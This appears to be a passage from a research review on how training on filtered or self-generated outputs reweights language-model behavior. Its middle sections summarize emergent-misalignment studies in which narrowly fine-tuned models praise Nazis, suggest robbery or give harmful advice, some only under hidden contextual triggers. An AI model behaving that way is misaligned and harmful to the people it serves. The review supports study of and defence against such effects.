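A positive J is reassuring only if the wrong answers are all about equally likely to pass. Suppose a check wrongly rejects 10% of honest solutions at random but always accepts one particular trick. If the trick is rare and nearly all other wrong answers fail, J will be close to 0.9. But each round of filtering makes the trick 1.11 times as common relative to honest solutions. A trick that started 3,000 times rarer than honest solutions would be equally common after about 76 rounds.

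### Training without a filter

If a developer trains a new model on all of the old model's responses, every weight is one, so the expected share of B stays the same after any number of rounds. B's share can still drift by chance in individual runs when the samples are limited. If each model exactly copied the frequencies in its training set, B would eventually disappear in 9,999 of every 10,000 runs and reach a 100% share in the other, leaving the average unchanged.

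Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether traits grow when models train on their predecessors' output. They used seven traits: sycophancy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, mystical "bliss", cynicism about humanity, pessimism about the chipmaker NVIDIA, and a tendency to give harmful advice. They trained a model on a small set of examples of one trait, then sampled responses from it, trained a fresh copy of the original model on those, and repeated the process. Another language model scored the trait from 1 to 100, and a trait counted as amplified if its score rose by at least 15 points by the fourth cycle or later.

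The traits mostly held steady or faded. In runs where models wrote and trained on free-form documents, only 12 of 270 showed amplification, although these runs covered just three of the traits. Amplification was also rare in chat training, and hard to reproduce. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model trained on 24 examples but faded almost to nothing with 26. When Roe and colleagues repeated the amplifying chat setups with new random seeds, 25% of runs amplified if they kept the same first model, but only 1 run in 170 did if they also retrained it. Larger samples made the traits more stable, as one would expect if the rare cases of growth came largely from chance.

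Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make one more likely relative to the other, gave a different result. In every pair, the preferred response came from the latest model and the other came from the original model. Each cycle started from the latest weights. This setup imitates a company that keeps updating its product for users who like the newest version best. Optimism and bliss grew reliably, cynicism grew moderately, and harmful advice hardly changed. When each cycle started again from the original weights, the traits mostly stopped growing.

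Roe and colleagues conclude that amplification requires continual training, and suggest resetting the model's weights as a defense. But they found no clear amplification when they trained a model continually on its own documents, so amplification also depends on the preference for the newer model, which gives the trait a weight above one.

Resetting may also protect less than it seems to. With unlimited data and training, DPO would multiply each response's probability under the starting model by

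(probability under the preferred model ÷ probability under the rejected model)^(1/β)

Suppose the only difference between the latest model and the original is that the odds of a trait have doubled. With β = 0.1, this factor would multiply the trait's odds by 2^10, or 1,024, even if training restarted from the original weights. The actual runs usually made a single pass through only 40 to 160 pairs per cycle, so each cycle probably changed the model only slightly. These small changes add up when the next cycle continues from the same weights, but a reset discards them. With resets, Roe and colleagues saw amplification only when they combined a large dataset with a learning rate that stayed high, and even then it stopped after the second cycle.

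When traits did grow, the writing usually got worse. One optimistic chat model eventually replied mostly with lucky emojis, and a model trained on documents full of harmful advice produced short, repetitive insults. Roe and colleagues see this loss of coherence as a natural limit on amplification, since such a model would be obviously broken. Continual DPO is more worrying because the models often remained fairly coherent, though their sentences became much shorter. The experiments were small, with models of up to 70 billion parameters and 12 test questions per trait, so they don't rule out slower changes in much larger training runs.

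Roe and colleagues contrast their findings with an earlier experiment on GPT-2, an old and much smaller model. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then repeatedly trained it on its own continuations of those articles. A classifier rated 53.7% of the first fine-tuned model's articles as right-leaning, and 67.6% after six more rounds of training.

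This is consistent with the prediction that unfiltered sampling leaves the expected share unchanged, because Wang and colleagues generated the articles deterministically, so the same prompt always gave the same text. Deterministic generation is a form of sharpening, which can turn a slight lean in the probabilities into a much larger one in the text.

Keeping 10% real articles in each training set lowered the right-leaning share to 42% by the tenth generation. But when Wang and colleagues started with only centrist articles, the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% even with real articles included. The added articles came from the same one-sided collection, so they kept the text readable without making it more balanced.

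## From reweighted responses to a retrained network

The calculations so far treat a model's responses to a prompt as a list of probabilities that a developer can multiply and rescale. A language model instead calculates probabilities one token at a time, using the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for every prompt. A few changed tokens can therefore change the whole response, and training on one kind of prompt can change the answers to another.

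### Changes at a few tokens

*Sparse but Critical*, by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning. One was trained with SimpleRL, a fairly conservative recipe that uses GRPO, and the other with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and lets a token's probability rise further in each update. The team compared each trained model's next-token probabilities with the base model's at every position in the trained model's responses, given the same preceding text.

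The difference, measured by Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. JS divergence is related to KL divergence but can't exceed 0.69 nats. The average was highest near the beginning of a response and rose a little again near the end, but large differences also appeared at scattered points in between. The probabilities of numerals and mathematical operators mostly stayed the same. The probabilities of connecting words and words that steer the reasoning changed more often, though the same word could change greatly in one context and hardly at all in another.

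To find out whether these few differences produced the gain in accuracy, the team mixed the two models. The base model wrote each solution, except that the trained model chose the token wherever the JS divergence exceeded a threshold. They also ran the experiment in reverse. The results on the AIME 2024 contest were:

| Main writer | Source of swapped tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens changed per response |
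|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL | 8.2% | over 25% | 38 (3.9%) |
| SimpleRL | Base model | 25.5% | under 8.3% | 29 (5.0%) |
| Base model | DAPO | 8.2% | over 44% | 280 (7.8%) |
| DAPO | Base model | 44.8% | under 8.5% | 173 (10.1%) |

On AIME 2025, swapping in 13 tokens from SimpleRL raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above SimpleRL's own 12.7%. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps allowed, so the gain didn't depend on a single token. When the base model's tokens replaced the trained model's, they mostly looked reasonable but still led to wrong solutions.

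In this experiment, the differences below the threshold seem to have contributed little to accuracy, although small changes per token can add up over a long response. It does not show that the base model could have found the better path unaided, because the trained model supplied the tokens and helped identify where they were needed.

The trained model also moved further from the base model than its accuracy gain required. An ideal reweighting could raise average accuracy from 8.2% to 25% with about 0.13 nats of KL divergence. The 38 changed tokens came from positions where the JS divergence was above 0.03. KL divergence is always at least twice the JS divergence, so these positions alone account for at least 2.3 nats, about 18 times the minimum. Training must also have changed which solutions the model wrote, or how it worded them, in ways that didn't affect correctness.

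At positions with a large divergence, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a base probability below 1%, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. The team cautions that these rare cases may still matter, since DAPO, the stronger model, had more of them. A long response can also be very unlikely under the base model even when each of its tokens ranks highly.

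The team also tried to apply the finding by giving more weight in training to tokens whose probabilities were already changing most. This raised average accuracy on three mathematics tests from 42.5% to 45.1%. But giving more weight to the tokens changing least raised it to 44.9%, so the experiment is weak evidence that training should concentrate on the largest changes.

Fine-tuning the same base model on 42,000 demonstrations distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, changed token probabilities at many more positions than reinforcement learning did, and these positions were spread throughout the response. It also more often promoted tokens to which the base model had given low probability. In a comparison using the same amount of data and number of training steps, fine-tuning on demonstrations changed the parameters more than reinforcement learning did, by a factor of 2.4 in the 32-billion-parameter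 model and 7 in a smaller one.

This comparison changes both the training method and the source of the responses, since the demonstrations came from another model and reinforcement learning used the model's own responses. Fine-tuning on a model's own filtered responses, as in rejection sampling, might therefore look more like reinforcement learning than like fine-tuning on these demonstrations.

### A mixture of characters

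In the ideal calculation, a filter on coding answers leaves answers about history or money unchanged. In a network, those answers depend on many of the same parameters as the coding answers, so fine-tuning on code can change them too. How they change depends both on the filter and on how the network learned to connect coding with those subjects in earlier training.

*The persona selection model* offers one explanation, in which training raises the weight of characters who would have given the trained responses. A small example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a model's answers come from a mixture of two characters, a malicious one with a probability of 0.001 and an ordinary one with the rest. If each training example is twice as likely to come from the malicious character, Bayes' rule doubles the odds of that character every time:

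odds after n examples = (1 ÷ 999) × 2^n

| Training examples | Probability of the malicious character |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 50.6% |
| 15 | 97.0% |
| 20 | 99.9% |

Suppose the malicious character would suggest a crime in 60% of its answers about making money, and the ordinary one never would. Ten coding examples would raise the rate of such answers from 0.06% to 30%, even though none of the examples mentioned money. If each example were only 1.1 times as likely under the malicious character, ten of them would raise that character's probability to just 0.26%.

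This idealization assumes a fixed set of characters, examples that count as independent evidence, and fine-tuning that follows Bayes' rule exactly. A real network need not contain separate characters, and the size of each update depends on settings such as the learning rate.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of such a spillover is a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

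The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% on a set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues had picked the eight because the answers were interesting, so the lower figure is probably a better guide to how common misalignment was.

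*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control experiments from the original work. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it gave the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The second control is especially useful because it kept the assistant's responses identical and changed only the apparent reason for them. An explanation based on character would predict that this change prevents broad misalignment.

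Researchers at OpenAI also found the effect outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. The model became broadly misaligned in all eight cases, but not when trained on correct advice in the same areas. After training on bad car advice, for example, it suggested bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurd advice. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was affected about as much, so the cause can't simply be that fine-tuning weakened the safety training.

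Reinforcement learning also produced the effect. The reasoning model o3-mini wrote its own responses, and a grader rewarded inaccurate ones. The model was shown no examples of the bad behavior, and the reward was a single number, yet it became misaligned on unrelated questions. This is closer to reweighting than the original experiment was, because every rewarded response came from the model itself. The trained model sometimes adopted personas, such as a "bad boy", in its written reasoning. The version without safety training became more misaligned than the ordinary one, which suggests that a model's starting tendencies matter more when it learns from its own responses.

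Misalignment rates can be much higher than in the first experiment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the misaligned share of answers from Llama-3.3-70B rose from 0.0% to 40.7% after fine-tuning on risky financial data. A measured rate of zero before fine-tuning doesn't show how rare the behavior was. Nadaf saw no misaligned answers in 400 samples from a model before fine-tuning, which is compatible with any rate below about 0.75%. The experiments therefore can't check the ideal calculation precisely.

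Training on insecure code doesn't have this effect on every model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 240 unfinished sentences. One began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, and about fetching a gun after training on insecure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned than their secure-code counterparts in both training runs. Three other models did so in one of the two.

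Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided any detectable misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long.

The delay is hard to reconcile with exact Bayesian updating. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant misalignment after eight training steps, or about 1,000 examples. If each example had been just 1.01 times as likely under a malicious character, exact updating would have raised that character's probability from 0.1% to about 96% by then. So even if the persona explanation is right about the direction of the change, it can't predict the speed from the number of examples alone.

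### Looking for personas inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in GPT-4o's internal activity using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity into many features, many of which respond to a recognizable theme. They trained the autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, then looked for features that became more active after GPT-4o was trained on bad advice. Strengthening one of these, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. *The persona selection model* notes that the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

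In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did similar work on four open models and searched a million web documents for text that activated the relevant features. They repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. These results link the misalignment to similar material in pretraining data, but don't show that removing those documents would have prevented it.

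Nadaf compared two explanations. On the inference account, the model treats bad advice as evidence about who is speaking and applies what it infers to every topic. On the accumulation account, the updates that improve performance on the narrow task also happen to affect other behavior. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers with instructions describing the speaker as either reckless or careful. The resulting differences in internal activity were similar across four unrelated subjects, which suggests the model already had a shared way to represent this trait.

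Removing those directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no such effect. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. Spreading a fixed amount of bad advice over four subjects also increased misalignment, which we would expect if varied examples are better evidence about a speaker's character.

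Some of Nadaf's other results are less favorable to the inference account. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the intervention may have blocked much more than a persona. The first training update on insecure code pushed the model toward misaligned answers only slightly more than the update on the same code with an educational purpose, and an update on harmless chat pushed it further than either. After training, the models given the educational purpose produced misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the others, which reverses the original result.

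Nadaf's model had also been through post-training before the experiment, so the shared representation may not have come from pretraining. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that internal activity in both pretrained and instruction-tuned models could help predict how badly particular answers would score after narrow fine-tuning. This suggests that some of the variation between questions predates post-training.

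### Inoculation prompting

If training changes a model's character because the examples are evidence about that character, supplying an innocent explanation for the examples should reduce the change. Inoculation prompting does this by adding a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts. Developers leave the request out when they use the model. In the mixture example, an ordinary character would also write insecure code if a user asked for it. Each training example would then be about equally likely under both characters, so the odds would stay near 1 to 999 however many examples there were.

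In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried this with two harmless traits. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model used both Spanish and capitals on other subjects too. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals.

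They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that caused emergent misalignment. In every case misalignment fell substantially, and the models still learned the narrow task. With insecure code, a longer instruction that mentioned subtle errors also worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention them failed. So the effect depended on the meaning of the instruction, not just on having extra text in the prompt.

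One of the three datasets contained only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. These answers are harmless, but training on them also caused some misalignment, and the instruction about malice reduced it. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still associated the answers with ill intent. That is possible, but it is hard to test from the training data alone if even harmless answers can count as malicious.

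*Inoculation Prompting* favors an explanation of inoculation that is more general than personas. An instruction that already brings out a trait makes the training responses less surprising, so there is less pressure to strengthen the trait everywhere. In one experiment, a small Qwen model was taught that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. Telling the model "You are Bob" then worked about as well for inoculation as asking for Spanish directly, though "You are Alice" had a weaker effect. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same title, found that how strongly an instruction brought out a trait before training predicted how training with it would affect the trait. The Spanish experiment doesn't require a change of character, so successful inoculation is only indirect evidence for personas.

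### Misalignment tied to particular contexts

The protection can also be narrower than it looks. Dubiński and colleagues retested the educational control with GPT-4.1. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when they added wording about preparing materials for a class, the average rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%.

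Mixing harmful examples with harmless ones produced the same pattern. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat seemed well aligned in standard tests, but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when asked to format its response as a Python string. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model answered "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" normally, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt said "fishing trip" instead.

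A single probability for a malicious character can't describe these results. The mixture would need characters who behave badly only in certain settings. The safe recipes would then be evidence against a generally malicious character, but not against one who is malicious only about fish. With enough such characters, however, the persona explanation could fit almost any result, broad or narrow, unless each character's probability were fixed in advance.

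Some of the cues look more like associations with words than inferences about character. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset of answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when the prompt had the same formatting as the training data. Inoculating it with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" usually reduced the rate to almost zero. But including that instruction at test time raised it to nearly 100%, and using "Never adopt any unexpected characters" at test time also produced substantial rates in some models.

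This also complicates the evidence that emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed it in a model trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and also got near-zero rates of misalignment on standard questions. But misaligned answers were still about ten times as common when the prompt resembled the original coding data. The remaining rate was only 0.41%, so the extra training removed most of the misalignment.

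Training a model on its own filtered responses can also produce these effects. Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious lies and kept the confident falsehoods. They discarded any response containing a word that began with "a" so that the training data would differ slightly from the model's usual output. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the remaining responses, with the instruction still in place. When they repeated the instruction at test time, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's lies. When they used instructions that only sounded similar, the model trained on its own responses showed no misalignment.

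### Selection among nearby networks

A developer can also apply selection to whole networks. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made thousands of copies of a model and, instead of training them further, added a small amount of random noise to each copy's parameters. They tested every copy on a set of training problems, kept the best, and combined those copies' answers to new problems by vote.

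With 50 copies voting and equal computation for training, this method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry, in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Some of those comparisons gave it an advantage, because the reinforcement-learning model gave only one answer while the 50 copies voted. Gan and Isola attribute the gain partly to better formatting and only partly to better reasoning.

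Their measurements suggest why random noise can work at all. Across Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share of noisy copies that beat the original by a given margin rose with model size. In a toy version, they trained small networks to continue curves. Adding noise to a network that had seen many kinds of curve produced many different continuations, including good ones. Adding noise to an untrained network produced almost no useful change, and adding it to a network that had seen only straight lines produced little variety to select from.

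The quantilizer's limit on how much a response's probability can grow also applies when a developer selects among networks instead of responses. If the developer keeps the best 50 of 5,000 copies, a response can be at most 100 times as likely, on average, among those 50 as among all 5,000. The limit doesn't hold if the copies vote, because voting can make the most common answer the only one given.

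Selecting a network for one task also affects how it performs on others. Gan and Isola tested 500 noisy copies on seven tasks and found that most were specialists. Some did well at mathematics and badly at chemistry, for example. A developer who chose copies only by their mathematics scores would also affect how the chosen copies answered chemistry questions, without having tested those answers.

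## Whether training reaches behaviors the base model could not

A trained model sometimes solves a problem that its base model seems unable to solve. Training may have created a new ability, or it may have made a rare success common. Researchers usually try to tell which happened by giving the base model many more attempts. They measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems.

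If the base model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the behavior was already in its output distribution, and training may only have made it more frequent. Zero successes are harder to interpret, because 1,000 attempts would usually miss a behavior that occurs once in 10,000.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the current debate by applying this test to reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but their base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Because pass@k measures only whether a model solves a problem, not how, Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained models'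 reasoning was under the base models. They concluded that the base models could already produce that reasoning.

It is odd that the base models overtook the trained ones, because an ideal reweighting would keep the trained model ahead at every k. At the optimum of a KL-penalized objective, a reward for correct answers raises the chance of success on every problem where success is possible but not certain. A base model can therefore overtake only if training made success less likely on some problems.

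Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of attempts, while the trained model always solves six of them and never solves the other four. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60% of the problems and the base model solves 5% on average. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model solves 99.9% on average, while the trained model still solves 60%. Losses like this must come from factors that the ideal calculation leaves out, such as small samples or parameters shared between problems.

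### Agent tasks

Mathematics is a favorable subject for base models because pretraining text includes so much of it. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng et al., 2026) tested whether the same pattern holds for agent tasks, in which a model calls tools and responds to the results over several turns. It compared 14 base models with their post-trained counterparts. The models had 3 to 35 billion parameters and came from the Gemma-4, Ministral-3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families.

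They used three benchmarks and gave each model up to 128 attempts per task. BFCL and ACEBench test whether a model can use software tools correctly. In WebShop, a model searches a simulated shop with 1,000 products and succeeds only if it buys one that fully matches the request. The results for gemma-4-31B on WebShop were:

| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
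| Solved every time | 0.0% of tasks | 26.0% |
| Solved at least once, but not every time | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The base model solved over 85% of tasks at least once, compared with 56% for the post-trained model, which it overtook after about three attempts. In the smallest Gemma pair, however, the post-trained model had still solved more WebShop tasks after 128 attempts.

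To summarize a whole curve in one number, Oh and colleagues measure how much a model gains from extra attempts. For a budget of K attempts, they define

S(K) = average over k from 1 to K − 1 of (pass@K − pass@k) ÷ (1 − pass@1)

The Sharpening Tax is the base model's S(K) minus the post-trained model's. At 128 attempts, it was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

A positive tax doesn't always mean that post-training lost tasks. Suppose a base model solves each task in 5% of attempts and the post-trained model solves each in 50%. Both would solve nearly every task within 128 attempts, but the tax would still be about 0.14, because the post-trained model needs fewer retries. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the tax combines lost tasks with faster success. The WebShop table is more direct evidence of lost tasks than the count of 36.

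Oh and colleagues also gave the base models a harness, a program that explained the available tools in plain text and converted the models' replies into tool calls. It included no solved tasks. Across eight base models on BFCL, the harness raised average pass@32 from 15% to 49%, and six of the eight solved nothing without it. The post-trained models used each benchmark's standard setup because the harness generally lowered their scores.

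Oh and colleagues turned off the thinking mode in which some post-trained models reason at length before acting, arguing that it would give those models extra computation per attempt. When they turned it on for two models on BFCL, the post-trained models improved, but the base models still caught up at large k.

The developers had not fully disclosed how they trained the models, so the results concern post-training as a whole and can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The base models' pretraining data may also have included tool use, since two Qwen3.5 base models could already produce usable tool calls without the harness.

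Some of the loss is avoidable. Oh and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Its pass@1 rose from 20.7% to 46.5%, but its pass@128 fell from 76.6% to 55.0%. They then raised the sampling temperature during training for puzzles the model kept failing and lowered it for easy ones. This brought pass@1 to 61.1% and pass@128 to 69.7%, removing about two-thirds of the drop in pass@128.

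### Longer reinforcement learning

The best-known contrary evidence comes from ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), Liu and colleagues argue that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that the starting model could not solve even with extensive sampling. The training used GRPO with a KL penalty but periodically reset the reference model. If each reset adopts a more recent model, the penalty starts again from zero, so many small permitted changes can add up to a large one.

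In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) retested two ProRL models with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the benchmark. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL. The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so it was not strictly a base model.

ProRL's second version solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Results for the first version varied by task:

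| Task | Attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring (hard) | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Graph coloring (hard) | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Leg counting | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Leg counting | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

On graph coloring, training made solutions the base model could already find far more common. On leg counting, it did the same for some questions, but the trained model no longer solved others. On three further tasks, including another kind of graph coloring, ProRL stayed ahead of the base model up to the largest number of attempts tested. Some expansion therefore held up even with many attempts, but newly solved questions made up only about 2% of the second version's successes.

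Chance may account for some of those 48 questions, since a question that a model solves once in 4,000 attempts might be solved in one round of sampling and not in the next. If training had changed nothing, gains and losses would roughly balance, so chance can't easily explain why losses outnumbered gains by more than three to one.

The same weakness affects *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), which followed problems that a model had failed in all of 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, though a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. But a model with a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and then a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 attempts without any training. Resampling the starting model would show how much of the gain came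 from retesting. A second experiment is less vulnerable because it compared whole benchmarks. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on the training that came before it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to unfinished pretraining checkpoints and improved both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model was first fine-tuned on solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mainly sharpened it. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent that searches for information. After three rounds of training, its best of two attempts beat the starting model's best of 16. Neither result is strong evidence of what the starting models could do with more attempts. A behavior with a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt would be missing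 from all 16 attempts 85% of the time.

### Known steps and new combinations

A long task can be practically impossible to solve by sampling even if the model usually gets each step right. Suppose a task has 100 independent steps, and a model completes each one correctly 80% of the time. It would complete the whole task about once in 5 billion attempts. If training raised the reliability of each step to 99%, the model would complete the task about 37% of the time.

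Shorter tasks could provide the successes needed for training. With only ten steps, the original model would succeed in 11% of attempts. If practice on these tasks raised the success rate of each step to 99%, and the improvement carried over to longer tasks, the model would have a realistic chance of completing the 100-step task. This would look like a new ability to someone counting only completed tasks, even though each step would require only ordinary reweighting, with a KL divergence of about 0.18 nats.

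This calculation assumes that a model able to perform each step will also combine the steps. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested that assumption with rules for changing strings of text. They first taught a model individual rules, then used reinforcement learning on problems that required applying one rule after another. The model learned to combine pairs of rules it had not seen together and to chain more than two. The skill carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's individual operations.

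Reinforcement learning taught the model to combine rules only when the training problems required it. In a post about the experiments, Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single rules improved the model's use of those rules but did not teach it to combine them. Training the model to predict the next token on the same composition data didn't produce a general ability to combine rules either.

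*Select and Improve* (2026) reported a less favorable result for chains of problems in finite-field arithmetic. When earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains, reinforcement learning enabled the model to solve chains of three to five parts. When fine-tuning had included no chains, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual parts.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) suggests why results might differ. It distinguishes how often a model produces complete solutions within a feasible number of samples from how reliably it performs each component alone. In experiments with three small models, some could perform every component but did not improve, because training never sampled a complete solution. After a modest amount of fine-tuning on combined tasks, they began to succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning could then produce large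 gains. Yuan and colleagues' model may have succeeded occasionally from the start, while the one in *Select and Improve* may not have.

A model that can combine a few skills can often combine more. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two-part problems, and its accuracy on three-part problems was 69%, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on ordinary problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Training carried over to games with more numbers and to forms of arithmetic expression absent from training. Both results are gains in generalization, but the three-part problems were already within reach without training on composed problems, since accuracy was 40%.

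The strongest evidence that training can reach behaviors the base model could not comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers created puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game about building factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. A solution is a program in a language the researchers invented, so a model could not have seen one in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems.

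Sun and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress because no attempt passed. They then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This helped at first, but the rate of complete solutions stayed below 0.01%. Using this partial credit only as a warm-up worked much better. After they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

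Partial credit played the same role here as the rising thresholds in iterated filtering, since it rewarded the better failed attempts until complete solutions began to appear. Each training step included 768 attempts, so a success rate of just 0.1% would have produced a complete solution in roughly every other step. Li and Liu would credit such a discovery to the whole process that made success reachable, including the reward design.

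The starting model had already been through post-training, so the experiment doesn't measure what a base model could do. Zero successes in 12,800 attempts is also compatible with an average success rate of up to about 0.02%. A behavior as common as B would fail to appear in that many attempts 28% of the time. Still, after training, the model solved these puzzles routinely, even though ordinary sampling had found no solution to reward. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The models' skills carried over to harder simulations and to new combinations of familiar ones, but usually not to simulations that needed a fundamentally different approach.

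### Rare habits at the start of training

Two models can score about the same before reinforcement learning and improve by very different amounts. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained the base models Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B identically on Countdown. Both began with low scores. After 250 steps, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

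Before training, Qwen showed four reasoning habits more often than Llama: verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning an approach that isn't working), setting intermediate goals, and working backward from the target. The difference was especially large for verification and backtracking, and Qwen's later improvement coincided with an increase in those two habits.

One experiment tested whether the habits caused the difference by first fine-tuning Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to demonstrate them. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on placeholder text of the same length didn't help, so the benefit did not come from longer responses alone. Solutions that showed the right habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

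After Llama learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two, as one would expect if rewards select the habits that help on the particular task.

Pretraining could supply the habits too. Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web text selected to include more of these habits, and Llama again matched Qwen's improvement. The experiments cover two small models and one game, but they show that models can differ in ways that a benchmark score doesn't measure and later training will amplify. They also make it harder to divide credit between the stages of training, since either more pretraining or a little fine-tuning could provide the habits that reinforcement learning depended on.

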